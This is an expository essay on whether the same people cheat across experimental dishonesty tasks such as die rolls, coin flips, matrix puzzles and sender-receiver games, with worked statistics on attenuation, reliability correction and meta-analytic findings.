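# Do the same people cheat across different experimental cheating tasks?

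## The four cheating tasks and the question of consistency

Behavioral economists and psychologists measure dishonesty mostly with short paid experiments. In these cheating tasks, a false report earns more than a true one and brings no punishment. The four main designs are a private die roll, a private coin flip, a sheet of number puzzles that people grade themselves, and a game in which one player sends another a message that may mislead. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled the research on these four designs, covering 565 experiments with about 44,000 choices. Most of that work is about how much groups cheat on average and what makes them cheat more or less.

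A separate question is whether the same people cheat in each task. If they do, a ten-minute die-rolling task reveals something about a person's honesty in general. Otherwise, its results may apply only to die rolls.

### What a participant does

The die-roll task comes from Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's *Lies in Disguise* (2008, published in a journal in 2013). They ran it with students in Zurich at the end of other researchers' sessions. Each student reads on a computer that they will get extra money for filling in a questionnaire, and that a die roll will determine the amount. A roll of 1 to 5 pays that many Swiss francs (a franc was then worth about 80 US cents), and a 6 pays nothing. The student is asked to roll several times to check that the die is fair, but only the first roll counts. The experimenters stay out of the room, and the extra rolls remove the evidence, since the number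 facing up at the end need not match the one reported. The extra rolls also make it easier to lie, because a student who rolled a 2 and then a 5 has at least seen a 5.

The coin flip has two outcomes instead of the die roll's six. The participant tosses a coin out of sight and reports the result; heads might pay a dollar and tails nothing. In a variant that researchers call the "mind game", the participant silently predicts the outcome, sees it, and then reports whether the prediction was right. Even if the experimenter watches the coin land, they can't tell whether the report is true, because only the participant knows the prediction. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, count this variant, which they trace to a 2013 study by Ting Jiang, as the same kind of experiment as the die roll.

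Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) measured cheating with a task that depends on effort instead of luck. In their matrix task, each puzzle is a grid of twelve three-digit numbers such as 4.56, and the participant has to find the two that add up to 10.00. Time runs out before most people finish. Participants then count the puzzles they solved and pay themselves for each one, typically about $1. Participants who could cheat reported about 10 percent more solved puzzles on average, and none of them claimed to have solved the whole sheet.

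One well-known result from that paper did not replicate. In the original experiment, people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles on average than people who had recalled books from high school. The *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, by Verschuere and colleagues (2018), repeated the experiment. According to the entry on *The Dishonesty of Honest People* in FORRT's catalog of replications, 19 new runs with 4,674 people gave a difference of 0.11 puzzles in the opposite direction, with a margin of error that includes zero. The failed replication concerns the effect of the moral reminder, and researchers still use the puzzle task.

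Gneezy's sender-receiver game (2005) needs two players. Only the sender knows what each of two options pays. Option A might pay the sender $5 and the receiver $6, and option B the reverse. The sender chooses between two messages, "Option A will earn you more money than option B" and the same sentence with the letters swapped, and the receiver then picks an option for both of them. If the receiver believes the false message, the sender gains $1 and the receiver loses $1. Gneezy also varied these amounts. In one version the lie gains the sender $1 but costs the receiver $10, and in another it gains the sender $10 and costs the receiver $10.

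### Inferred and observed cheating

Of the 389 people who took the Zurich die roll for the first time, 35 percent reported a 5. In an honest group, about 17 percent would, so many of these people lied. The data don't show which ones, because the experimenter knows the odds but not what each person rolled. This is inferred cheating, which can be detected only in a group's reports.

Group data can still be used to estimate how many people were honest, provided that nobody lies to earn less. Only 6.4 percent of the students reported a 6, which paid nothing. On that assumption, they had all rolled a 6 and reported it honestly. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi put the honest share of the group at about 6 × 6.4, or 39 percent. They estimated that at most 22 percent would have reported a 5, the best-paying number, whatever they rolled. Reports of 5 made up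 35 percent of the total, compared with the 17 percent expected by chance, and the estimate is (35 − 17) × 6/5, where the factor 6/5 adds back the maximizers who rolled a 5 and had no need to lie. Reports of 4 were also more common than chance would predict, at 27 percent. Some people evidently raised their number but not to the best-paying one, which researchers call a partial lie.

In a coin-flip task, if 75 out of 100 people report heads, about 50 of them saw heads and 25 lied. About 50 people saw tails and so had a reason to lie, which puts the cheating rate, the share of people who cheat in a task when they have the chance, at about half. But a report of heads doesn't prove that a particular person lied, and some of the 50 who saw heads would presumably have lied if they had seen tails. We can't tell this from their honest reports, and luck of this kind weakens any correlation between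 two such tasks.

Experimenters can observe whether each person cheated if they have a record of the true result. They always have one in the sender-receiver game, because they set the payoffs. Experimenters using the matrix task either observe individual cheating or infer it at the group level. Some compare a group that grades itself with a group whose answers they check, and infer the cheating from the difference. Others, as Gerlach and colleagues describe, have participants write their score on a separate slip and use a hidden code to link the slip to the worksheet.

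A die roll can also leave a record if a computer does the rolling, but this changes what people report. Abeler and colleagues ran a random draw on a computer and found significantly less over-reporting than when only the participant knew the outcome, despite a double-blind procedure meant to assure participants that a lie would have no consequences for them. Nobody lied downward, which supports the assumption behind the arithmetic above. In Zurich, by contrast, hiding the report made no detectable difference. Students who dropped their leftover coins in a box in sealed, untraceable envelopes took about as much as students who left the envelopes on their desks, and the roll itself was secret in both cases. People seem to mind a record of the true outcome more than a record of their claim, so an experimenter who wants data on individuals may have to accept that recording the outcome makes it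 a somewhat different task.

An observed false report is also not always cheating. In the matrix task, people sometimes miscount or wrongly believe they have found a pair. In the sender-receiver game, by contrast, some senders who are recorded as honest are trying to deceive. Sutter (2009) asked senders which option they expected the receiver to choose, and concluded that around 30 percent told the truth in the hope that the receiver would disbelieve it.

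Inferred cheating is ambiguous because people can make the same false report in different ways. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* (Muñoz García, Gil-Gómez de Liaño and Pascual-Ezama, 2023) reviews newer versions of the die task that can distinguish between individuals. Some participants never roll, some keep rolling until a good number comes up, and others roll once and misreport the result. A person who is unwilling to invent a number but willing to roll again can cheat on the die task in a way that the matrix task does not allow.

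### How the tasks differ

| Task | Who knows the truth | Inferred or observed | Partial lie possible | Identifiable victim | What the report is about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Die roll | Participant | Inferred | Yes | No | Luck |
| Coin flip | Participant | Inferred | No | No | Luck |
| Mind game (coin) | Participant | Inferred | No | No | Luck |
| Matrix task | Participant; also the experimenter in the coded version | Either | Yes | No | Skill |
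| Sender-receiver game | Sender and experimenter | Observed | No | Yes, the receiver | Payoffs that the experimenter set |

In their usual versions, the coin flip and the mind game match in every column, while the die roll and the sender-receiver game differ in every column. If someone lies about a die roll and then sends an honest message, we cannot tell why from these two tasks alone. The person may have wanted to spare the receiver, or may not have wanted the experimenter to know about a lie.

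A few experimenters have changed one feature of a task at a time. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran a version of the die-roll task in which another student received whatever the first one left of the five francs. Reports shifted toward lower numbers, but with about 80 people in each group, the shift was too small to rule out chance. Abeler and colleagues counted almost a dozen studies in which the money came from another participant, and behavior in them was very similar to behavior in other studies. Adding a victim is therefore not enough to make people behave in a die-roll task as they do in a sender-receiver game.

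Many researchers treat the die roll and the coin flip as two versions of one task, but Gerlach and colleagues point out that the die allows smaller lies. Someone who rolls a 3 can report a 4, while someone who tosses tails has to claim the opposite of what happened. A person willing to tell only small lies could therefore cheat with the die and stay honest with the coin.

### What counts as consistency

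Cross-task consistency is the degree to which the people who cheat more in one task are also those who cheat more in another. Imagine twenty people who each do two tasks, and suppose that everyone has the chance to cheat in both and that the experimenter knows for certain who did. Ten people cheat in each task, so the cheating rate is 50 percent both times. There are many ways for this to happen, among them these:

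| Of the ten who cheated in the first task, how many cheat in the second | Of the ten who were honest in the first, how many cheat in the second | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | −1 |

In the top row the same people cheat twice. In the middle row, knowing what someone did in the first task is no help in guessing what they will do in the second. In the bottom row everyone switches. For tasks in which a person either cheats or does not, the correlation is

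r = (b − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two cheating rates and b is the share of the whole group that cheats in both. With both rates at one half this comes to (b − 0.25) / 0.25. The cheating rates fix how much overlap chance alone would produce, and the correlation depends on how far the real overlap departs from it.

Equal cheating rates are therefore not evidence that the same people cheat in different tasks. Gerlach and colleagues found that a similar percentage of people lie in die rolls and in matrix tasks, but this finding fits every row of the table.

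They also found that liars in the die roll lie to a considerably greater degree. One possible reason is that top scores are rare in the matrix task, so a top claim looks suspicious, whereas a 5 is as likely as any other roll. People can tell bigger lies in one task than in another and still be consistent in the sense used here. Consistency is high if the same people cheat on both tasks, even if they claim the maximum on the die and only an extra puzzle or two on the matrix sheet. Two people can also both cheat every time, with one always taking a little and the other always taking everything.

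Stability means that a person does the same thing when the same task is repeated. In the chapter *Character and Consistency* of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, the philosopher John Doris defines stability as reliable behavior over repeated trials of similar conditions, and consistency as reliable behavior across conditions that "may vary widely" in how much they favor that behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) gives the example of temperance: someone may eat moderately every time they go to a restaurant and still not drink moderately.

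The Zurich experiment offers a small test of stability, because 111 students took part in it twice. They claimed more the second time, when the share reporting a 4 or a 5 rose from 52 to 77 percent. There was some sign that differences between students persisted: 66 percent of those who first reported a 5 did so again, while 38 percent of those who first reported 3 or less reported a 5 the second time. But the groups were small, and a test across the full range of second reports did not rule out chance (p = 0.17). Even a firm result would apply only to the die task and would not show whether the same people cheat on the matrix task.

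### Where the question comes from

The question is much older than these tasks. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May reported what happened when they gave schoolchildren opportunities to cheat in a range of situations. The correlation between a child's honesty in any two situations was only around 0.20. In the group of twenty above, a correlation of that size would mean that six of the ten people who cheated in the first task also cheated in the second, compared with five expected by chance.

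Many readers took such a weak link as evidence that there is no general trait of honesty. Doris's standard for a trait shows why. A person who has the trait must behave accordingly with a probability "markedly above chance", and six in ten is not obviously that far above five in ten. People must also behave differently from one another in the situation, because being honest where everyone is honest is little evidence of any one person's character. The cheating tasks meet this second condition well.

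The figure is less decisive than it looks, because a single test is a rough measure of a child and rough measures correlate weakly. It also doesn't count against narrower traits. Doris and his fellow skeptic Gilbert Harman, who built their case mainly on experiments about helping strangers, accepted that people have stable habits within one kind of situation. They denied that most people have traits broad enough to carry over from one kind to another.

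The dispute has carried over to adults. *The Adaptive Liar*, an economics working paper, opens with the unsettled debate over whether honesty is a general trait or whether honesty in one situation is independent of honesty in another. The four modern tasks could help settle it, but researchers have seldom compared them. In 2019 Gerlach and colleagues knew of only three direct comparisons, all between the die roll and the matrix task. One found more dishonesty with the die, and another suggested the opposite. The team knew of no study that had compared the sender-receiver game with any other task.

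## How luck and unequal cheating rates hide consistency

To interpret a low correlation between two cheating tasks, we need to know how high it could have been. Suppose the same 30 percent of a group cheat whenever they lose in either task, and everyone else never cheats. These people are perfectly consistent, but if each task is a single coin flip, the two sets of reports will correlate at only 0.23, because half of the honest people win each flip and their reports look just like the cheaters'.

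Chance or error in the measurements lowers the correlation a researcher observes, by an amount that depends on the task. Statisticians call this attenuation.

### Where the 0.23 comes from

Let p be the probability of winning honestly and d the share of people who cheat whenever they lose. Cheaters always report a win, and honest people report one with probability p. The probability that a random member of the group reports a win is therefore

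q = p + (1 − p)d.

Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) use the same equation in *Who lies?* to analyze single coin flips and die rolls. For a fair coin and d = 0.3, it gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

Luck in one task has nothing to do with luck in the other, so the reports can correlate only because cheaters and honest people differ. If we score a win as 1 and a loss as 0, cheaters average 1 and honest people average p, a gap of 1 − p. With a share d of the group on one side of that gap and the rest on the other, the covariance between the two reports is (1 − p)²d(1 − d). Dividing by the variance of a single report gives the correlation:

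r = (1 − p)²d(1 − d) / [q(1 − q)].

For the coin, that is 0.0525 / 0.2275, or 0.23.

The formula simplifies to r = (1 − p)d / q, the share of reported wins that are false. If 65 out of 100 people flipping a coin report heads and 15 of them are lying, the correlation is 15/65, or 0.23. The correlation is higher when honest wins are rarer. With the same cheating rate but a 10 percent chance of winning, 37 people in 100 report a win and 27 of them are lying, which gives 0.73. The correlation is also higher when more people cheat. With the coin, perfect consistency produces a correlation of 0.09 if 10 percent of people cheat and 0.33 if half do.

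Suppose people do two die-roll tasks in which a six pays the most, and the same 30 percent always claim a six while the rest report honestly. Cheaters average 6 and honest people average 3.5, so the covariance between the two reports is 2.5² × 0.21, or 1.31. The variance of each report is 1.31 plus 2.04 from the luck of the honest 70 percent, so the correlation is 1.31/3.35, or 0.39. Recording only whether each person claimed a six would give a correlation of 0.60, because differences among honest rolls of one to five would no longer count.

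Repeating the task also makes consistency easier to detect. Over ten coin flips, honest people usually get close to five heads, while cheaters in this simple model claim all ten. The reported totals from two such sets of flips correlate at 0.75.

| Task, done twice by a group in which the same 30 percent always cheat | Correlation between the reports |
| --- | --- |
| One die roll; cheaters roll twice and report the better number | 0.07 |
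| One coin flip | 0.23 |
| One die roll; cheaters claim a six | 0.39 |
| One draw with a 10 percent chance of winning | 0.73 |
| Ten coin flips; cheaters claim ten heads | 0.75 |

The top row is included because some real cheaters only reroll. If all of them did, a pair of die rolls would give almost no information about who the cheaters are, even though they cheat every time.

The correlation of about 0.20 that Hartshorne and May found among schoolchildren would be close to perfect consistency if it came from two coin flips. (They didn't use coin flips, so this doesn't rescue their result.)

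### Spearman's correction

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a way to undo attenuation. It requires the reliability of each measure, which is how well the measure correlates with a repeat of itself. The corrected correlation is

r_corrected = r_observed / √(r₁r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two reliabilities. In the coin example, each flip has a reliability of 0.23, since a repeat of the same flip by the same people would correlate with it at 0.23. The corrected correlation is 0.23 / √(0.23 × 0.23) = 1, which is the right answer.

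Researchers have to estimate the reliabilities, and when reliabilities are low and the sample is small, errors in those estimates can badly distort the corrected correlation. Suppose 100 people flip the coin twice. The true reliability is 0.23, but the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.04 to 0.41. If both tasks have the same estimated reliability and the observed correlation between them is 0.23, the corrected correlation is 0.56 with an estimate of 0.41 but almost 6 with an estimate of 0.04, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

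In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker advises reporting a corrected correlation above 1.0 as 1.0. That keeps the value within the possible range, but it also makes noise look like perfect consistency. Schumacker also cites Paul Muchinsky's (1996) warning that corrected correlations are not suited to hypothesis tests and do not replace precise measurement.

The usual confidence intervals don't help much because they treat the reliabilities as known. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, proposes intervals that account for uncertainty in the observed correlation and both reliabilities. These tend to be too wide, but in small samples they contain the true value far more often than the usual ones.

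The formula has no usable answer when the estimated reliability is zero or negative. With single coin flips and 50 people, this would happen about one time in twenty. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025), a statistics paper on a similar correction, flags or discards such cases. If a researcher discards them, the remaining samples will, on average, overstate the task's reliability.

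### Counting the people who lose twice

Counting the people who report two losses is a more direct way to detect consistency despite luck. If nobody lies to earn less, these people really did lose twice and were honest both times, so their number depends on how many people are honest in both tasks.

Suppose 1,000 people flip one coin in each of two tasks, and the cheating rate is 30 percent in both. If the same people cheat both times, 700 are honest throughout, and a quarter of them, 175, report two losses. If cheating in one task is independent of cheating in the other, 490 are honest throughout, and about 122 report two losses.

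| Reports in the two tasks | The same 30 percent cheat both times | Cheating is independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two wins | 475 | 422 |
| A win, then a loss | 175 | 228 |
| A loss, then a win | 175 | 228 |
| Two losses | 175 | 122 |

In both columns, 650 people report a win in each task, so an experimenter who looked at the tasks separately could not distinguish the two cases.

The calculation can also be reversed to work out consistency from the reports. The share of people who are honest in both tasks, h, is the share who report two losses divided by the probability of honestly losing twice, which is 0.25 here. This gives 0.175/0.25, or 70 percent, in the first case and 0.1225/0.25, or 49 percent, in the second. The share who cheat in both tasks is h + d₁ + d₂ − 1, where d₁ and d₂ are the two cheating rates. This share is 30 percent in the first case and 9 percent in the second, and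 the correlations between cheating in the two tasks are 1 and 0. Isabel Thielmann and colleagues use a fuller statistical model, discussed later, to separate cheating from luck in similar tasks.

This method needs large groups. With 1,000 people, the gap between 175 and 122 is more than four times the typical chance variation in either count. With 100 people, the expected counts are about 17 and 12, and a difference of that size often arises by chance. If there is no consistency at all, the estimated correlation will usually fall within 0.27 of zero with 1,000 people, but only within 0.85 of zero with 100. Heck and colleagues ran into the same problem when linking single reports to personality scores. The earlier studies had a median of 196 participants, but their simulations showed that at least 3,200 were needed for a good chance of settling whether a small effect exists.

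Even a group of 1,000 people may be slightly luckier or less lucky than expected. *A method to estimate mean lying rates and their full distribution* accounts for this in single tasks by putting upper and lower bounds on the share of a group who lied.

Another problem remains however large the sample is. The arithmetic above assumes that each person either always cheats in a task or never does. Suppose instead that all 1,000 people are alike, and each has a 30 percent chance of lying after any loss. About 122 of them will report two losses, just as if different people cheated in each task. Nobody in that group is more dishonest than anyone else, so there are no differences between people to carry over from one task to the other, and the correlation is zero. Most readers would not take a correlation of zero to mean that everyone is equally dishonest.

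Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018) show in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* that if each person plays a single win-or-lose round of one task, any result is compatible with everyone having the same tendency to lie. To find out whether people differ, the experimenter needs each person to play more than one round.

### Estimating how often a person lies

With repeated rounds, it becomes possible to estimate an individual cheat rate, the probability that a particular person lies after losing. Harmon (2021), in *Measuring Individual Dishonesty Using (Repeated) Probabilistic Lying Games*, sets out the estimator:

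individual cheat rate = (share of rounds reported as wins − p) / (1 − p).

Someone who reports eight heads in ten flips gets an estimate of (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.6. The estimate is right on average, even after a single round, but one round is almost useless for judging a person, because an honest person who flips one coin gets either 1 or −1.

Harmon separates two sources of error. One is luck in the outcomes. The other is that people don't behave the same way every time, so someone who generally lies after half of their losses may lie after more or fewer of them in a given session. If each decision to lie is independent of the others, Barfort and colleagues show that the variance of the error for a person with cheat rate θ over K rounds is

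θ(1 − θ)/K + p(1 − θ)/[(1 − p)K].

The left-hand term comes from the person's own variability and the right-hand term comes from luck. More rounds shrink both terms, and a lower chance of winning shrinks the luck term.

Barfort and colleagues accordingly had 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen play 40 rounds of the mind game, silently guessing a die roll instead of a coin flip. Each match between guess and roll paid 2 kroner, about 33 US cents. An honest student would average between six and seven matches and have about a 12 percent chance of getting ten or more, but 73 percent of the students reported at least ten.

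The students' individual cheat rates varied widely, with a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.39. Depending on the statistical model, 14 to 17 percent of the students almost never cheated and 17 to 23 percent cheated almost every time. The rest were spread in between, so the coin examples simplify by assuming that people either always or never cheat.

After 40 rounds, the estimate of an honest student's cheat rate is typically off by only about 0.07. If these students played the whole game twice and each kept the same cheat rate, their scores would correlate at about 0.97, according to the error formula. If they flipped a coin once on each occasion instead, the correlation would be about 0.18, even though the students would be just as consistent.

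Measuring cheating this precisely also makes it less secret. No single report can be proved false, but a student who reports 40 matches out of 40 has almost certainly lied. Some people who would lie about one coin flip may hold back when repeated lies would give them away, although this evidently didn't deter the many students who cheated practically every time.

Repeated rounds also provide the reliability estimate that Spearman's correction needs. Harmon splits each person's rounds into two halves and estimates the cheat rate from each. Luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, so the covariance between the two estimates equals the variance of the true individual cheat rates. Harmon developed this method for studies that relate cheating to something else, such as corruption, but it also works for two cheating tasks. The corrected correlation is the covariance between the tasks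 divided by the square root of the product of the two split-half covariances. Each task needs at least two rounds.

This depends on a person's lies in one half not affecting their lies in the other. Someone who has just told several lies might feel obliged to be honest for a while, or might get used to lying. Harmon suggests leaving a gap between the halves so that these effects can fade, and dropping early or late rounds if people are still learning or getting tired. A gap won't help if the effect lasts for the whole session. Experimenters who run two different tasks back to back have the same problem.

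Die rolls with six possible payments are harder to analyze than coin flips. Harmon measures each person's average misreport (their average claim minus 3.5), but this mixes how often a person lies with how much. Someone who adds 1 to every roll below six lies five times as often as someone who turns each 1 into a 6 and reports everything else honestly. Yet both report 2, 3, 4 and 5 one time in six each and 6 one time in three, so their reports can't distinguish them, however many times they roll.

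### Unequal cheating rates

Even if luck played no role and the experimenter knew exactly who cheated, the correlation could fall well short of 1 simply because more people cheated in one task than in the other.

Imagine that each person has a single level of willingness to cheat, and that each task has a threshold above which people do it. In one task the threshold is high and the most willing 30 percent cheat. In the other it is lower and the most willing 50 percent cheat. Out of 100 people, 30 cheat in both tasks, 20 cheat only in the more tempting one and 50 cheat in neither. Nobody cheats only in the less tempting task. One disposition explains everything, yet the correlation is

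(0.30 − 0.30 × 0.50) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.65.

No arrangement of the same 100 people can produce a higher correlation. In general, if the lower cheating rate is d₁ and the higher one is d₂, the maximum correlation is √[d₁(1 − d₂) / (d₂(1 − d₁))].

Spearman's correction doesn't remove this ceiling. If both tasks in the example were single coin flips, the reports would correlate at 0.18. Correcting for luck would raise the correlation back to 0.65, and a researcher who didn't know about the ceiling might conclude that honesty is only moderately consistent.

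Cheating rates can differ a lot even between versions of one task. Schild, Moshagen and colleagues (2020), in *May the odds — or your personality — be in your favor*, asked 1,058 people online to flip a coin 15 times and report how many heads they got. Each person could earn a 75-cent bonus by reporting enough heads, and the number required varied. When an honest person had a 1.76 percent chance of qualifying, an estimated 29 percent of people were willing to cheat. When the chance was 69.64 percent, the estimate was 64 percent. With these two rates, the correlation between cheating in one version and cheating in the other could not exceed 0.48.

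The differences across all eight versions in that experiment were small enough to be due to chance. But across three studies with 5,297 people, Schild and colleagues found more cheating when an honest win was more likely, plausibly because a likely win is easier to claim without looking like a liar. Making wins rare to reduce the role of luck may therefore also change how many people cheat. Each person in the first experiment saw only one version, so the results can't show whether the people who cheated when a win was unlikely would also have cheated when it was likely.

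A researcher can avoid the ceiling by measuring what share of the people who cheat in the less tempting task also cheat in the more tempting one. In the example all of them do, compared with the 50 percent we would expect by chance. A researcher could also divide the correlation by its ceiling, but like Spearman's correction, this magnifies any error in the estimate. With cheating rates of 5 and 50 percent, the ceiling is 0.23, so dividing by it more than quadruples the error. The result would also depend on the few people who cheated in the less tempting task.

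### Mistakes and suspicion when cheating is observed

Tasks with a record of the true result avoid the problem of lucky winners, but they have other errors. In the matrix task, these are mainly arithmetic mistakes. Heyman, Vankrunkelsven and colleagues (2020), in *When Cheating is an Honest Mistake*, gave 20 puzzles to economics students at KU Leuven in Belgium. Each puzzle contained a decoy, a pair of numbers that added up to 9.9, 10.1 or 11 instead of 10. The students kept their worksheets while they reported their scores, and then had to hand them in after all. A code in invisible ink linked each worksheet to the reported score.

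The experimenters projected the correct solutions in one of two lecture halls before the students reported their scores. Without the solutions, 40 percent of students claimed more puzzles than they had solved, a typical figure for this task. With the solutions, 16 percent did, although they had just as much opportunity to lie. About half of the students in each hall had circled at least one wrong pair. Of the students who had, 75 percent claimed too many puzzles in the hall without the solutions, compared with 19 percent in the hall with them.

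Perhaps seeing the right answers made it harder to justify a lie. Heyman and colleagues reply that the students who had made no mistakes should then also have lied less when they saw the solutions, but 8 percent of them overclaimed without the solutions and 14 percent with them. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, since there were only 119 such students and a rate of 8 percent could not fall much. Mistakes were probably also more common than in the original version of the task, where only three of the puzzles had decoys. Still, in an experiment by Kajackaite (2018) that Heyman and colleagues cite, 29 of 100 people overreported by honest mistake and only six underreported. Mistakes of this kind don't cancel out, because a person who circles a wrong pair counts it as solved.

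Counting honest mistakes as cheating can greatly reduce the correlation between tasks. Suppose 16 percent of people cheat on the matrix task, another 24 percent make honest mistakes, and the researcher counts all 40 percent as cheaters. If the same 16 percent cheat in a second task that has no errors, the correlation will be 0.53 instead of 1.

Honest mistakes can also raise the correlation. Someone who is careless with numbers on one task will probably be careless on another, so two arithmetic tasks could appear to identify the same cheaters when they actually identify the same people who are bad at arithmetic. Repeating the task wouldn't reveal this, because people would repeat their mistakes and the measure would look reliable. *How often do you cheat?* (Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer, 2024) used a task without arithmetic that Liu and colleagues had designed to reduce honest mistakes.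 Participants look for differences within each of 80 pairs of pictures, and 40 of the pairs have none.

People may be as wary of a worksheet that someone could trace to them as they were of the computerized draw in Abeler and colleagues' experiment. If this suspicion cuts the cheating rate from 30 to 10 percent in one of two tasks, the correlation between the tasks can't exceed 0.51, even if those who still cheat are the most willing ones. But cautious people may stop while trusting people carry on, in which case that task partly measures trust in the experimenter.

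Researchers can avoid raising suspicion by recording the true results without participants' knowledge. Harmon describes an experiment by Kroell and Rustagi (2021) that did this with a die that sent each result to the researchers over Bluetooth. Such a record removes the effect of luck and shows whether someone tells many small lies or a few big ones. But a person's own choices would still vary. If the Copenhagen students each had two chances to lie after a loss and the experimenter saw the truth both times, their choices would correlate at only about 0.62, even if each student's underlying cheat rate stayed the same.

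## What the meta-analyses say, and why they say little about individuals

Two meta-analyses cover much of the research on these tasks up to about 2018. Both report how much groups cheat on average, but neither compares the same people's behavior across tasks.

### How much people cheat on private draws

In their 2019 *Econometrica* paper, Abeler and colleagues combined 90 studies from 47 countries, with 429 experimental conditions, 44,390 people and 270,616 reports. They included only tasks in which people report a private random outcome, such as a die roll, a coin flip or a guess in the mind game, so their data exclude the matrix task and the sender-receiver game.

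To compare tasks with different payoffs, they turn each claim into a standardized report. For a claim above the honest average, this is

r = (claim − honest average) / (highest payoff − honest average).

For a claim below the honest average, the denominator is the honest average minus the lowest payoff. If a die pays its face value in dollars, the honest average is $3.50. Claiming a 6 then scores 1, a 5 scores 0.6, a 4 scores 0.2, a 3 scores −0.2, a 2 scores −0.6 and a 1 scores −1. A large honest group averages about 0, although no single roll scores 0.

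The average standardized report was 0.234, so people passed up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. With a maximum payoff of $1, people would take home about 62 cents on average, compared with 50 cents for an honest group.

This average counts every report equally, so someone who played 40 rounds counts 40 times. About a quarter of the people did repeated tasks, and they made nearly nine tenths of the reports. When Abeler and colleagues counted each person equally instead, the average rose to 0.321, which means people passed up about two thirds of the possible gain. The average rose partly because people claim less in repeated tasks, by about 0.12 after adjusting for other differences between the studies.

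The size of the payoff hardly mattered. The most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and an extra dollar changed the average standardized report by no more than 0.005 in either direction. Students' reports were about 0.1 higher than other people's, and women's were about 0.06 lower than men's. People claimed slightly less when the money came from another participant instead of the experimenter, by 0.05 or 0.10 depending on the method of comparison.

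### Average rates in the four tasks

Gerlach and colleagues also covered the matrix task and the sender-receiver game. They report 565 experiments in their abstract, but the numbers for the four tasks add up to 558. They counted each experimental condition as one experiment, and together the experiments contain 44,050 choices. This total is close to the number of people in the other meta-analysis only by coincidence, but the two meta-analyses share many die-roll and coin-flip studies, so we should expect similar results on those tasks.

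| Task | Experiments | Choices | Average standardized report | Share who lied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sender-receiver game | 165 | 9,243 | 51% | 51% |
| Coin flip | 163 | 13,879 | 31% | about 30% |
| Die roll | 129 | 14,835 | 30% | 52% |
| Matrix task | 101 | 6,093 | 17% | 48% |

The percentages exclude 50 conditions in which experimenters reminded people of ethical rules or told them how others had behaved. The share who lied comes from a smaller dataset than the standardized report does. In the coin flip and the die roll, it is an estimate of the share of people with an unlucky outcome who lied.

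In the sender-receiver game and the coin flip, people can't lie partially, so the two percentages are almost the same. A standardized report of 31 percent in the coin flip means that 66 percent of people reported a win, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

The meta-analysis counts any task with two possible outcomes as a "coin flip", as a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada notes. Some of the "coin flips" are therefore die rolls in which only one number wins, and some of the "die rolls" are series of coin tosses in which each head pays.

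### The same share of liars, but larger lies

The die roll and the matrix task have almost the same share of liars, but the average standardized report is nearly twice as high in the die roll. This is possible because the average standardized report combines how many people lie with how much they lie. If 50 out of 100 people lie, the average is 50 percent when every liar claims the maximum, but about 17 percent when each takes only a third of what they could.

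Dividing the standardized report by the share of liars gives the size of a typical lie. Liars took about 58 percent of what they could have taken in the die roll (30/52) and about 35 percent in the matrix task (17/48). Lies were similarly small in the matrix experiments with data on individuals, where people who overclaimed had about 14 unsolved puzzles on average and claimed to have solved four of them.

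Gerlach and colleagues tested two explanations. One is that top scores are rare in the matrix task. In 91 percent of the matrix experiments, nobody solved every puzzle. Across experiments, claims were larger where more people could honestly earn the top payment, but the share of liars was not higher. This fits the idea that people who are willing to lie avoid implausible claims. The other is that some participants in the matrix task may have suspected that their true scores were being secretly recorded, as they were in 75 percent of the matrix experiments. Only 4 percent of the die-roll experiments recorded the true roll. If we take their regression at face value, rare top scores account for about 6 points of the 13-point gap and recording for about 4, but both estimates have wide margins of error.

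The two shares of liars may also be less alike than they look. The die-roll estimate, like the one from Zurich, is based on the assumption that only honest people report the lowest number. But someone who rerolls once and reports the better number will still report the lowest number one time in 36. In tasks with a single roll, about 7 percent of people reported the lowest number, which implies that 58 percent lied if liars make up a higher number, or about 70 percent if they reroll instead. Gerlach and colleagues treat their 52 percent as an upper limit, but it could be too low if rerolling is common.

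The matrix figure of 48 percent is probably too high, because it includes honest mistakes like those in the Leuven experiment.

A much smaller share of people lie in the coin flip than in the die roll. One reason may be that the coin flip does not allow small lies. Experimenters also ran coin flips in the field more often than some other tasks, and people cheat less in the field than in the laboratory. But a gap of 17 percentage points remains after Gerlach and colleagues adjust for the setting, the participants and the payoffs.

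### Publication bias and retractions

If researchers publish striking results and leave others unpublished, the published averages will be wrong. A common check is whether small studies give more extreme results than large ones. Gerlach and colleagues report substantial evidence of publication bias in almost all their measures, but the results of their tests don't agree well. For standardized reports, comparing small and large studies suggested bias only in the matrix task, and that result was borderline. Two correction methods lowered the matrix average strongly and the die-roll average somewhat. They hardly changed the coin-flip average, and one raised the sender-receiver average.

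The averages are probably more trustworthy than claims about what makes people cheat, because studies usually get published for finding a difference between conditions, not for finding a high or low cheating rate. When they compare their two methods, Abeler and colleagues similarly expect publication bias to exaggerate differences between conditions of the same study, but to have much less effect on comparisons across studies, which the original researchers never set out to make.

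Bartoš, in *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research*, examined 286 test results from 99 articles. Their distribution suggests that many studies are missing from the literature and that few published findings would replicate. Of the 61 articles with more than one test result, 11 had results that were too good to be true because they varied less than they should have by chance alone.

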